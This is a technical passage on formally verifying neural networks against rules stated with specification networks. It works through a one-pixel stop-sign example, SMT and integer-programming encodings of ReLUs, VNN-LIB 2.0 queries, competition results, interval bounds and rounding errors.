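Dankworth and colleagues also encountered vacuous truth in practice. On the biased images, a network could follow the rules perfectly because its inner layers never detected "red" or "octagonal". The team therefore decided not to use compliance with the rules as its main measure of success.

### Cost, independence and coverage

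| Approach | Training for a new concept | Where the concept comes from | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | A complete detector network | A separate network that receives the pixels | All inputs that the precondition allows |
| Cheng and colleagues | A small classifier and labelled images | Late layers of the network under verification | All features within the recorded ranges |
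| Mangal and colleagues | None, once the map exists | The same network's features and CLIP's captions | All features within chosen boxes |
| Schwalbe and colleagues | A small model and labelled images | Inner layers of the same network | Test images, or images met in operation |

Shared features reduce the solver's work most when the detector is attached near the network's output, because few layers then remain to be verified. But Dankworth and colleagues point out that simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers and fade later. Attaching the detector earlier would preserve more information about the sign, though the solver would then have to reason about every layer after that point. Dankworth and colleagues also point out that CLIP can confuse similar shapes, such as a circle and an octagon.

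It is harder to make the detector independent of the network under verification again. If two photographs produce the same features, a detector that receives only those features must give the same answer for both. Suppose the controller's early layers turn a stop sign at dusk into the same features as an empty road. The attached detector then reports no stop sign, so the property holds even though the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues' advice to train the detector and the controller on different data cannot prevent this, because the information is lost in layers that the two share.

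*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) takes its specification from the network being verified, so the two are not independent. The specification is a pattern of active and inactive neurons that the network shows for most images of a class, and the property is that every input with this pattern receives that class. These inputs can include test images too far from any reference photograph for a robustness proof to cover. But the pattern has no meaning outside the network, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024), which searches for the smallest sufficient patterns, still reports that formal checks are impractical for state-of-the-art networks.

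A detector attached to the controller's own features is best suited to finding a controller that recognizes a stop sign but fails to act on it. Finding one that never recognizes the sign requires a separate detector that processes the pixels itself, and the solver then has to handle both networks in full.

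## Turning the property into a formula a solver can decide

A solver needs a single formula that covers the controller, the detector and the rule connecting them. The extended version of Xie and colleagues' paper shows how to build one from any NESAL property. If the networks use ReLUs, the formula contains only linear equations and inequalities, combined with "and", "or" and "not". Such formulas belong to linear real arithmetic, which is decidable. This means an algorithm can settle every formula in it in a finite number of steps.

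The one-pixel camera is small enough to do the whole translation by hand. Its input $x$, the redness of the pixel, again lies between 0 and 1, but now each network consists of a single ReLU neuron (with $r$ for ReLU, as before):

$$g = r(2x - 1) \qquad b = r(4x - 2.8)$$

The detector outputs yes if $g$ is above 0.5. The controller's output $b$ is a braking score, and the car brakes if $b$ is at least 0.4. The property is therefore

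$$g > 0.5\ \rightarrow\ b \ge 0.4$$

### A few constraints for each neuron

Xie and colleagues give every neuron $v$ a variable $X_v$ for its output and an auxiliary variable $Y_v$ for the weighted sum to which it applies its activation function. If that function is the ReLU, the constraint is

$$Y_v = \sum_u w_{uv} X_u\ \wedge\ (Y_v \le 0 \rightarrow X_v = 0)\ \wedge\ (Y_v > 0 \rightarrow X_v = Y_v)$$

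where $u$ runs over the neurons that feed into $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the connection. Constants such as −1 and −2.8 don't appear because Xie and colleagues count them as part of the activation function. Albarghouthi keeps them in the sum, which is easier to read. With $s$ for the detector's sum, its constraint becomes

$$s = 2x - 1\ \wedge\ \big((s \le 0 \wedge g = 0)\ \vee\ (s > 0 \wedge g = s)\big)$$

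The "or" replaces the two if-then statements, as in Bollig's version. The forms are equivalent because every number $s$ is either at most 0 or greater than 0.

Solvers for integer programming, a form of linear optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, have no "or". There, the on-or-off choice becomes a variable of its own. *Reluplex* (2017) uses a pair of on and off variables and a very large constant $M$ for this. The same constraints with one variable $k$, which must be 0 or 1, and with $t = 4x - 2.8$ for the controller's sum, are

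$$b \ge 0,\quad b \le Mk,\quad t \le Mk,\quad -M(1-k) \le t - b \le M(1-k)$$

If $k$ is 1, the last constraint forces $b = t$. If $k$ is 0, the others force $b = 0$ and $t \le 0$. The constant $M$ only has to be large enough not to exclude any value that can actually occur. Here $t$ lies between −2.8 and 1.2, so $M = 3$ is large enough.

The formula for a whole network, which Xie and colleagues write as $\varphi_f$, is the conjunction of the constraints for its neurons. Its length grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections, so it can be quick to write down even when it is slow to solve. Albarghouthi credits the first encoding of this kind to Pulina and Tacchella in 2010. *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for checking compressed networks, still builds its formulas from the same sums, ReLU cases and negated output property.

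### Searching for a violation

The verification condition $\psi$ states that if the inputs satisfy the precondition and all the networks compute correctly, then the postcondition holds:

$$\psi = (\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_{g_1} \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{g_k}) \rightarrow \varphi_{post}$$

The property requires $\psi$ to be valid, or true for every choice of numbers. Solvers answer a different question, whether a formula is satisfiable, or true for at least one choice. Negation connects the two, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation has no solution. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the negation is

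$$\neg\psi = \varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_f \wedge \varphi_{g_1} \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{g_k} \wedge \neg\varphi_{post}$$

Xie and colleagues point out that this form is practical to use with specialised solvers for ReLU networks, because the networks' constraints appear in it without a "not" in front, which is the input those solvers are designed for.

For the toy example, the solver has to satisfy all of these lines at once:

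$$0 \le x \le 1$$
$$s = 2x - 1,\quad (s \le 0 \wedge g = 0) \vee (s > 0 \wedge g = s)$$
$$t = 4x - 2.8,\quad (t \le 0 \wedge b = 0) \vee (t > 0 \wedge b = t)$$
$$g > 0.5,\quad b < 0.4$$

The last line is the negated postcondition, that the detector outputs yes and the car does not brake. Both sums use the same $x$, so the formula doesn't need a separate line requiring both networks to receive the same image.

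One solution is $x = 0.78$, which gives $s = g = 0.56$ and $t = b = 0.32$ and makes every line true. The solver reports this value as a counterexample, but every redness strictly between 0.75 and 0.8 breaks the property.

Suppose the developer retrains the controller, and the constant 2.8 becomes 2.6. Trying $x = 0.78$ again gives a braking score of 0.52, which is enough, but a proof has to cover all four combinations of the two ReLUs:

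| Detector's ReLU | Controller's ReLU | With 2.8 | With 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Impossible: $g = 0$, but $g > 0.5$ | Impossible: $g = 0$, but $g > 0.5$ |
| Off | On | Impossible: $g = 0$, but $g > 0.5$ | Impossible: $g = 0$, but $g > 0.5$ |
| On | Off | Impossible: $x > 0.75$, but $x \le 0.7$ | Impossible: $x > 0.75$, but $x \le 0.65$ |
| On | On | Possible: $0.75 < x < 0.8$ | Impossible: $x > 0.75$, but $x < 0.75$ |

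The bounds come from solving each line for $x$. When the detector's ReLU is on, for example, $g > 0.5$ means $2x - 1 > 0.5$, so $x$ must be above 0.75. When the new controller's ReLU is also on, $b < 0.4$ means $4x - 2.6 < 0.4$, so $x$ must be below 0.75, and no number satisfies both. All four cases fail with 2.6, so the formula has no solution and the property holds for every pixel value from 0 to 1.

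The table also shows why such formulas are decidable. Fixing all the on-or-off choices leaves only linear inequalities, and linear programming can check whether they have a common solution. There are finitely many choices, so the search always ends.

Albarghouthi describes a basic search algorithm called DPLL modulo theories. It first treats each equation or inequality as a true-or-false statement, ignoring its numerical meaning, and looks for a combination of truth values that satisfies the logic. In the toy formula, it might start with "$s \le 0$", "$g = 0$" and "$g > 0.5$" all true. A separate routine for linear arithmetic then checks whether any numbers fit the combination. Since $g$ cannot be both 0 and above 0.5, the algorithm excludes this combination and looks for another. It stops when numbers fit or no combination is left.

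### Why the answer is correct

The method relies on the formula describing exactly what the network does. Xie and colleagues state this as a lemma. When the input variables of $\varphi_f$ are set to an input $x$, the other variables satisfy $\varphi_f$ if and only if each one has the value that its neuron computes on $x$. In particular, whenever the formula is satisfied, the output variables equal $f(x)$.

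The proof goes layer by layer. The input variables are correct by assumption. If all variables up to some layer are correct, the equation for each sum in the next layer allows only one value, the sum the network computes. That sum is either positive or not, so only one ReLU case applies, and that case allows only one output. The input therefore determines the value of every other variable.

Because the formula neither omits nor adds any behaviour of the network, it rules out both false proofs and spurious counterexamples.

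The theorem about properties follows from the lemma. In its correct form, it reads:

The network $f$ satisfies the property $P$ if and only if $\neg\psi$ is unsatisfiable. If an assignment satisfies $\neg\psi$, its values for the input variables give an input on which $P$ fails.

To see why, suppose an assignment satisfies $\neg\psi$. By the lemma, its values are those of an actual run of the networks. The run's inputs satisfy the precondition and its results break the postcondition, so the run is a counterexample. Conversely, given any counterexample, we get a solution by running the networks on it and assigning each neuron's value to its variable. So $\neg\psi$ has a solution exactly when the property has a counterexample.

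The theorem as printed in the extended version reverses the condition, stating that $f$ satisfies $P$ if and only if $\neg\psi$ is *satisfiable*. For the first toy controller, $x = 0.78$ satisfies $\neg\psi$, so under the printed condition the property would hold because of an input that violates it. This is clearly a writing error, since the same sentence adds in brackets that $\psi$ is valid, which is the correct condition, and the next sentence says that a solution of $\neg\psi$ violates the property. The text just before the theorem also has $\psi$ where it needs $\neg\psi$. Elsewhere, the extended version, the conference version and the description of the verification tool all give the right direction, so the error doesn't affect the method.

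Xie and colleagues prove the lemma for one network and note that the theorem extends to several. This is easy because the lemma applies to each network separately, as long as no two networks share variables for their neurons. A network that runs twice, as in a robustness property, needs two sets of variables. With only one set, the formula would force both runs to be identical, and every network would appear perfectly robust.

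### The highest score and the distance between images

The toy controller compares one score with a threshold, whereas "decelerate" in the stop-sign property is shorthand for three comparisons. With $y_1$ to $y_4$ as the scores for left, right, accelerate and decelerate, they are

$$y_4 > y_1\ \wedge\ y_4 > y_2\ \wedge\ y_4 > y_3$$

Whether to write $>$ or $\ge$ depends on how the car breaks ties. In Bollig's definition, a classifier with tied top scores picks the lowest-numbered class among them. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the car accelerates (class 3) instead of braking (class 4). A formula with $\ge$ would count this as braking, so the solver could "prove" a property that the car violates.

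The negated postcondition needs the opposite statement, that the controller does not choose "decelerate":

$$y_1 \ge y_4\ \vee\ y_2 \ge y_4\ \vee\ y_3 \ge y_4$$

This "or" gives the solver another choice to make, besides those from the ReLUs. One can also split it into three queries, one for each command that might be chosen over braking. The property holds only if none of the three has a solution.

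Robustness properties also need a distance between images. Xie and colleagues use the maximum norm in their experiments, which is the largest difference between corresponding numbers in the two images. The largest difference is at most $\varepsilon$ exactly when every difference is, so

$$d(x^*, x) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{becomes}\quad -\varepsilon \le x_i - x^*_i \le \varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i$$

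For the traffic-sign images with 2,700 numbers, this gives 5,400 linear inequalities with no "or". If the distance is in the postcondition, however, the formula has to state that the distance is *greater* than $\varepsilon$. One property that Xie and colleagues test requires two networks to give almost the same outputs. If the networks have 43 outputs, its negation is that at least one output differs by more than $\varepsilon$ in either direction, which makes 86 alternatives.

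The Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, also has a linear encoding, with an extra variable for the size of each difference. The Euclidean distance involves squares, which linear arithmetic can't express. Adding polynomials keeps the problem decidable, but according to Albarghouthi the best known algorithms take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

### Why the specification network needs no special treatment

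The formula $\neg\psi$ encodes the detector and the controller in the same way, as lists of sums and ReLU cases. Xie and colleagues stress that it makes no difference to the logic which one is a specification network.

The rule "if the detector outputs yes, the car brakes" is equivalent to "if the car does not brake, the detector outputs no", and both produce the same formula, so a counterexample does not identify the faulty network. At $x = 0.78$, the controller may have missed a stop sign, or the detector may have reported one that isn't there, and someone has to look at the image to find out which.

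Roy and colleagues' VNN-LIB 2.0, the field's file format, also treats all the networks alike, with no keyword for a specification network. A query consists of a version number, a list of networks with their inputs and outputs, and a list of assertions. The solver takes the query and the network files and determines whether some input makes all the assertions true.

The person who writes the query must therefore negate the rule. For the toy example, the assertions have to include $g > 0.5$ and $b < 0.4$. Asserting the rule itself would make the solver search for an image on which the car obeys it, and the solver could return any pixel on which the detector outputs no. The format also has no "not", so the writer has to turn "not at least 0.4" into "less than 0.4". Since each network declares its own input, a query about 2,700-number images needs 2,700 equations to give both networks the same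 image.

### Activation functions outside the linear fragment

The encoding works for any activation function that consists of finitely many straight pieces, each of which becomes one case. Examples are the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, and max-pooling, which passes on the largest of several values.

The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth curves, and both involve the exponential function. The sigmoid is

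$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and Bollig writes $y = \sigma(z)$ as the constraint $y\,(1 + e^z) = e^z$, which is no longer linear. The lemma still holds with this constraint, but the solver may not be able to decide the formula. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) proves that verification with a set of activation functions including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with the exponential function is. Alfred Tarski posed that problem, and Bollig's notes list it as unsolved. (Albarghouthi groups the exponential with the cosine as functions that make satisfiability undecidable. For the exponential alone, this goes further than the known results.)

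*Verisig* (2018) proves that the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their parameters. For deeper networks, it argues that the problem becomes decidable if every constraint may be violated by a small amount.

The usual solution is to approximate the curve. Albarghouthi divides the sigmoid's inputs into intervals and allows any output within the sigmoid's range on each interval. For inputs between 0 and 1, the output may be anything from 0.5 to 0.73. The solver can then pair an input of 0.01 with an output of 0.72, although the true value is about 0.50. As with other over-approximations, proofs remain valid but counterexamples can be spurious. Using more and narrower intervals reduces this problem but gives the solver more cases to check. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a solver that refines its linear approximation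 of sigmoid and tanh step by step.

The formula can often leave out a smooth function in the network's last layer. Many classifiers end in a softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the comparisons for "decelerate" can use the scores before the softmax. A detector that outputs yes when a final sigmoid exceeds 0.5 does so exactly when the sum inside it is positive. This shortcut fails for a property about the probability itself, such as "at least 90% certain". For a property about confidence, Xie and colleagues avoid the problem by using a linear definition, the score of one class minus the sum of the others divided by the number of classes.

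Rounding errors affect ReLU networks too. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare its numbers as "real", which Roy and colleagues define as explicitly permitting the solver to ignore these errors. The second toy controller has no margin for them, because the detector outputs yes just above 0.75 and the car brakes from exactly 0.75. If a chip stored weights and constants in steps of one eighth, 2.6 would become 2.625. At $x = 0.755$, the detector would then output 0.51, still a yes, but the braking score would be 0.395 and the car would not brake.

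## Running the check: the first experiments and what solvers can handle now

Xie and colleagues implemented the translation in a program called the Neuro-Symbolic Verifier (NSV), which they built by modifying an existing solver, Marabou. Marabou could already decide formulas made of sums and ReLU cases, but it accepted only one network per problem. In their March 2022 preprint, they list three changes. They extended the input language so that a user can load several networks and write a NESAL property about them, added a record of which variables and constraints belong to which network, and extended the reports so that a counterexample can consist of inputs to several networks. The core of the solver needed no substantial changes.

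### The 2022 experiments

Xie and colleagues wanted to show that existing software can check neuro-symbolic properties and that the counterexamples become more informative. They say they were not interested in speed or large networks, and their networks are tiny.

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, which has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign. They included only the first ten classes of sign. The paper does not list these classes, so the stop sign may not have been among them. The sign images were shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels to keep the verification tractable. The networks have 256 inputs, one for each pixel. A colour image would need 768, so the red of a sign could have appeared only as a shade of grey.

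Property P1, class agreement, is a simplified stop-sign rule. For a class $c$, the detector $g$ outputs 1 if it recognises that class and 0 otherwise, and the classifier $f$ has to agree:

$$g(x) = 1\ \rightarrow\ f(x) = c$$

P2 concerns confidence on realistic inputs. Here $g$ is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and a small difference between $x$ and $g(x)$ suggests that $x$ resembles the training data:

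$$\big(d(g(x), x) \le \varepsilon\ \wedge\ f(x) = c\big)\ \rightarrow\ \text{confidence} > \delta$$

The formula for P2 requires only a confident classification, although Xie and colleagues describe it as requiring a correct one too. It doesn't require correctness because $c$ is the class that $f$ chose, and nothing else in the formula specifies what the image shows.

P3 requires two networks to compute nearly the same scores on every input, which would be useful to know before replacing one with the other:

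$$d(f(x), g(x)) \le \varepsilon$$

All the networks used ReLUs, in one or three hidden layers:

| Property | Images | Hidden units in $f$ | Hidden units in $g$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Digits, 28 × 28 | 30 | 30 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| P1 | Signs, 16 × 16 | 36 | 15 | Proved in every case |
| P2 | Digits, 14 × 14 | 10 | 10 | Counterexamples |
| P2 | Signs, 16 × 16 | 10 | 10 | Counterexamples |
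| P3 | Digits, 28 × 28 | 60 | 60 | Counterexamples |
| P3 | Signs, 16 × 16 | 105 | 105 | Counterexamples |

Each dataset had ten P1 tasks, 200 P2 tasks (ten values of $\varepsilon$ combined with twenty of $\delta$) and ten P3 tasks. Repeating these five times with different networks gave 2 × 5 × 220 = 2,200 tasks across the two datasets. Each task had a time limit of 1,800 seconds on a computer with a 1.8 GHz Intel i5 processor and 8 GB of memory.

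The many counterexamples are unsurprising, because Xie and colleagues did not train the networks to satisfy the properties, and the preconditions of all three properties allow every possible image, including random noise. P3 is especially demanding because it requires two separately trained sign classifiers to agree on all 43 scores, to within 0.14 at most, for every possible greyscale image.

### Fifty proofs that were probably vacuous

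The study's only proofs are the 50 for P1 on traffic signs (ten classes, five repetitions each). In the preprint, Xie and colleagues write that the low resolution of the images probably caused the classifiers to satisfy the property. But in the published version of July 2022, they write that the low resolution probably made the property vacuously true, because the detector did not recognise its class.

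An if-then statement is vacuously true when its "if" part never occurs. For example, the one-pixel camera could have the detector $g = r(0.2x - 0.1)$, which outputs yes when its value is above 0.5, as before. Its largest value, at $x = 1$, is 0.1, so it never outputs yes. Every controller then passes, including one whose braking score is always 0. The solver reports no counterexample, as it would for a controller that brakes correctly.

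The later explanation fits the results better. A proof of P1 covers every pattern of 256 grey values, so if a detector output 1 on some patch of noise, the classifier would have to pick the matching class out of 43 there too. The digit classifiers failed such a test in every task that finished, so good classifiers are unlikely to explain 50 successes out of 50 on the signs. Training could also plausibly produce a useless detector. If all 43 classes are equally common, a detector that always outputs 0 is right on 42 images out of 43, and these detectors had only 15 hidden units to improve on that.

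An additional query can settle the matter. It leaves out the controller and asks the solver only for an input on which the detector outputs yes:

$$\varphi_{pre} \wedge \varphi_g \wedge (g = \text{yes})$$

If this query has no solution, the property is vacuous. If it has one, the solver returns an image. For the original toy detector, $g = r(2x - 1)$, it might return $x = 0.9$, where $g$ is 0.8. This query is easier than the main one because it contains only one network. Often no solver is needed, since any photograph on which the detector outputs yes is a solution. Xie and colleagues state the vacuity as a belief and do not support it with a query of this kind.

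A detector can pass this test by outputting yes on a single image of noise, even if it never does so on a real sign. The property would then require nothing of the car on the road, so it is better to check that the detector outputs yes on real photographs of the sign.

If all 50 proofs were vacuous, the first experiments in neuro-symbolic verification did not prove that a network responds correctly to anything. They still show that the software works, since it answered all but one of the tasks within half an hour.

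### The stop-sign rule as a query

NSV had its own input language. Most other tools read VNN-LIB, whose version 1.0 allows only one network per query. To check the stop-sign rule in that format, an engineer has to merge the controller and the detector into one network file that feeds the same image to both and returns both sets of outputs.

Merging networks was common in VNN-COMP, the competition for verification tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe one example in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a benchmark that joins a network producing sheared versions of a handwritten digit to a digit classifier. The task is to prove that the classifier labels all the sheared versions correctly. The first network serves as a specification network because it defines which distortions count as shearing. The designers of another benchmark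 had to add a connection that copies a network's inputs to its outputs, since the format did not allow a direct comparison of the two.

Roy and colleagues point out that if a property uses the same network twice, a solver working on the merged file cannot reuse the bounds it computed for one copy on the other.

Version 2.0 removes the need to merge. Matthew Daggitt announced it on vnn-list, the field's mailing list, in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published its formal definition in May 2026. For a camera with just two pixels, the stop-sign query could look like this:

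```
(vnnlib-version 2.0)

(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [4]))

(declare-network detector
  (declare-input  Z float32 [2])
  (declare-output D float32 [2]))

; pixel values lie between 0 and 1
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))

; both networks receive the same image
(assert (== X[0] Z[0]))
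(assert (== X[1] Z[1]))

; the detector scores "yes" above "no"
(assert (> D[1] D[0]))

; the controller does not choose "decelerate"
(assert (or (>= Y[0] Y[3]) (>= Y[1] Y[3]) (>= Y[2] Y[3])))
```

`Y[0]` to `Y[3]` are the scores for left, right, accelerate and decelerate, and `D[0]` and `D[1]` are the detector's scores for no and yes. The last assertion treats a tie as a failure to brake. An image that makes all the assertions true is a counterexample. Deleting the last assertion turns the file into the vacuity test.

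The format also lets a query refer to the values in a hidden layer, so it can connect a small detector to the controller's features by setting the detector's inputs equal to those values. If a query declares that two networks are equal, or that they have the same structure but different weights, the solver can share its deductions between them. It can't do this for a detector with a different architecture, which Xie and colleagues prefer for the sake of independence.

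Tools do not have to support all of this. The standard lets a tool declare that it accepts only queries about one network. In the 2025 competition, networks that belonged together still ran as merged files.

### Why exact checking is hard in the worst case

Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, who work on the verifier α,β-CROWN, call formal verification "NP-complete and slow" in their slides for *Clip-and-Verify*. For ReLU networks, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a counterexample exists.

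A problem is in NP if a short hint makes a "yes" answer easy to confirm. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the hint is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, because linear programming can settle the rest in reasonable time. No one knows of such a short hint for a "no", so a proof that the property holds is much harder to double-check than a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require solvers to supply proofs that others can check.

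"Complete" means the problem is as hard as any in NP. The way to show this is to rewrite a problem already known to be that hard as a question about a network. *Reluplex* did this in 2017, and a benchmark by Edoardo Manino in the 2025 competition uses the same idea to test solvers on questions with known answers. The starting point is 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

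Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The example clause fails only if $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1, and a single ReLU can detect this:

$$r(c - a - b)$$

It gives 1 in that case and 0 in the seven others. One such unit for each clause is enough, and the formula is satisfied when all of them give 0. A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, however, and the query has to exclude these. For an input $x$ from 0 to 1, the expression

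$$r(x) - r(2x - 1)$$

is 0 at both ends and positive everywhere between them. At $x = 0.3$, for example, it is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and at $x = 0.7$ it is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A formula with 20 variables and 80 clauses therefore becomes a network with a single hidden layer of 80 + 2·20 = 120 units. An input for which all these expressions are 0 exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

A solver that quickly settled every query about ReLU networks would thus also quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows a method that does. This doesn't determine how long a particular network takes, and solvers often do far better than the worst case. But adding a detector increases the maximum number of combinations of active and inactive ReLUs that a solver may have to check. In the traffic-sign experiments, the classifier's 36 ReLUs allow up to $2^{36}$ combinations, and the detector's 15 multiply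 this number by 32,768.

### What the competition tools settle

The tools have improved greatly since the first experiments. The 2025 competition ranked seven tools, and Marabou was not one of them. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the main track in 2025, it settled 2,575 tasks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437 and PyRAT with 2,092.

The networks in these tasks are much larger than those used in 2022. Kaulen and colleagues list image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters in the main track, and the additional track included one with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The totals do not show how many tasks on the largest networks were solved. Vision transformers, a more recent design, are hard to verify, so their benchmark uses scaled-down classifiers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, which classify about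 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

The traffic-sign benchmark was also in the additional track in 2025, because fewer than half of the teams voted to put it in the main track. Its networks have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters, nearly all restricted to +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy in a car. The two versions for larger images classify 96% and 95% of German signs correctly, but the version for 30 by 30 pixel images classifies only 82% correctly. Tools had 480 seconds for each task.

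These sizes don't show that solvers can now check the stop-sign rule for a million-parameter controller. Most image tasks in the competition concern a tiny neighbourhood of one photograph, where most ReLUs can't change state. In the toy example, the controller's sum is $4x - 2.6$ and the detector's is $2x - 1$. If $x$ stays within 0.01 of 0.9, the first sum lies between 0.96 and 1.04 and the second between 0.78 and 0.82. Both ReLUs are therefore on, and the solver has nothing to split. If $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, both are undecided and there are four cases. The stop-sign rule covers all images, so it resembles the second situation, but with thousands of pixels.

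Some competition tasks cover an entire input space. One benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, differs from most others in this respect, according to its proposal. The benchmark's networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. A network that takes a camera image of modest size has about a thousand times as many inputs.

### Bounds instead of exact answers

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025) give up exactness for speed in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*. They use relaxation, which here means the interval analysis described earlier.

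Their driving example is close to the stop-sign rule. Two networks with six layers each receive the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and of a car stopped in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The rules are that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must do exactly one of the two actions. Braking always obeys these rules, while accelerating obeys them only if the road is clear, so the probability of compliance is

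$$p(\text{brake}) + p(\text{accelerate})\,(1 - p(\text{red light}))\,(1 - p(\text{car in front}))$$

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, this is 0.7 + 0.3·0.4·0.2 = 0.724. Manginas and colleagues count an image as robust if the result stays above 0.5 for every image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it. To check this, they add the calculation to the end of the networks and propagate the intervals through the combined system.

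The comparison with Marabou is indirect because Marabou did not support all the operations in these systems. On a simpler task, checking the robustness of a single small digit classifier, Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image. The relaxation took about 0.09 seconds per dashcam image, with two networks and 230,400 numbers per image. Manginas and colleagues also measured how much precision the relaxation loses in the arithmetic part, using a system that adds handwritten digits. With five digits, treating the sum exactly proved 78.31% of the cases robust, and the relaxation proved 76.67%. At a larger distance, the exact treatment did not finish any five-digit case in 72 hours. Both methods used intervals for the network itself, so these figures do not show how much precision is lost in that part.

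The driving results give some idea of that loss:

| Distance $\varepsilon$ | Dashcam images proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These distances are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a camera with 256 brightness levels records them in steps of about 0.004. Even the largest distance in the table is a quarter of a step, so no two different pictures from such a camera are that close together. The 0% does not mean that the networks failed on these images, because the intervals may have been too wide to show whether they did. Manginas and colleagues expect that training the networks specifically for verification would allow much larger distances.

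Intervals can also fail to prove the stop-sign rule when it is true, as it is for the toy detector and the controller with the constant 2.6. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, intervals give a detector output between 0 and 1 and a braking score between 0 and 1.4. These ranges seem to allow a yes (above 0.5) together with a score below 0.4, because separate intervals do not record that both numbers depend on the same pixel.

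Splitting the range solves this. For $x$ up to 0.75, the detector output is at most 0.5, so it does not report a stop sign. From 0.75 upwards, the braking score is at least 0.4, so the car brakes. These two intervals are enough for a proof. With many pixels, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Halving the range of each of 256 pixels just once gives $2^{256}$ boxes. Tools that combine bounds with splitting must therefore choose the few splits that matter and discard parts of the input space early. α,β-CROWN gained a technique for this in 2025, and its developers report that the technique cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

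### Real numbers and rounded ones

A proof over real numbers can fail on a chip that rounds, as in the earlier example of constants stored in steps of one eighth. Rounding also makes the result depend on the order of the operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, but doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Different hardware can add up the same layer in a different order and so get a different result.

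This affected the 2025 competition, where the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. Kaulen and colleagues had not encountered this in earlier years. The organisers therefore scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, they accepted a total of 51 fewer proofs from NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT, while α,β-CROWN kept all of its proofs.

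One remedy is to prove a slightly stronger rule. Suppose that rounding never changes the toy networks' outputs by more than 0.01. The engineer then asks the solver to prove

$$g > 0.49\ \rightarrow\ b \ge 0.41$$

If the chip computes a detector output above 0.5, the exact value is above 0.49. The proof then guarantees that the exact braking score is at least 0.41, so the computed score is at least 0.4 and the car brakes. The controller with the constant 2.6 fails this stronger rule, for example at $x = 0.75$, where its score is exactly 0.4. A controller with the constant 2.5 passes, because $g > 0.49$ means that $x$ is above 0.745, and the score is then above 0.48. For a large network, someone first has to work out how big the rounding errors can get.

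A solver can also account for rounding itself, and PyRAT's developers say their bounds do. The query above uses `float32` rather than `real`, which in VNN-LIB 2.0 means the answer should apply to rounded arithmetic. But Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX, the standard file format for the networks, has no formal definition of what a file computes. A working group has been writing such a definition for part of the format since 2024 and has not announced a release date.

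## Limiting the search to images that could occur

The stop-sign rule applies to all possible images, and nearly all of them are noise that looks like television static, which no camera on a road records. One such image is still enough to refute the rule. A developer who receives it as a counterexample learns little about how the car will drive, and can't get a proof without first making the controller behave sensibly on static.

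Another network can narrow the search. It can act as a filter, so that the property applies only to images it accepts, or it can generate images from a short list of numbers, so that the solver searches over those numbers instead of pixels.

### Images that an autoencoder can reproduce

Xie and colleagues use a filter. Their specification network $g$ is an autoencoder, and the property covers an image only if the autoencoder's copy of it is close enough to the original:

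$$\{true\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(x)\ \wedge\ y_2 \leftarrow g(x)\quad \{d(x, y_2) \le \varepsilon\ \rightarrow\ P(x, y_1)\}$$

Here $P$ is the property the developer originally wanted to prove. For the stop-sign rule, $P$ would include the detector, so the solver would have to handle three networks.

The filter works because the autoencoder has a bottleneck. In the digit experiments, it reduces 196 pixels to the values of 10 hidden units and rebuilds the image from them. It can do this accurately only for images with the regularities it learned in training.

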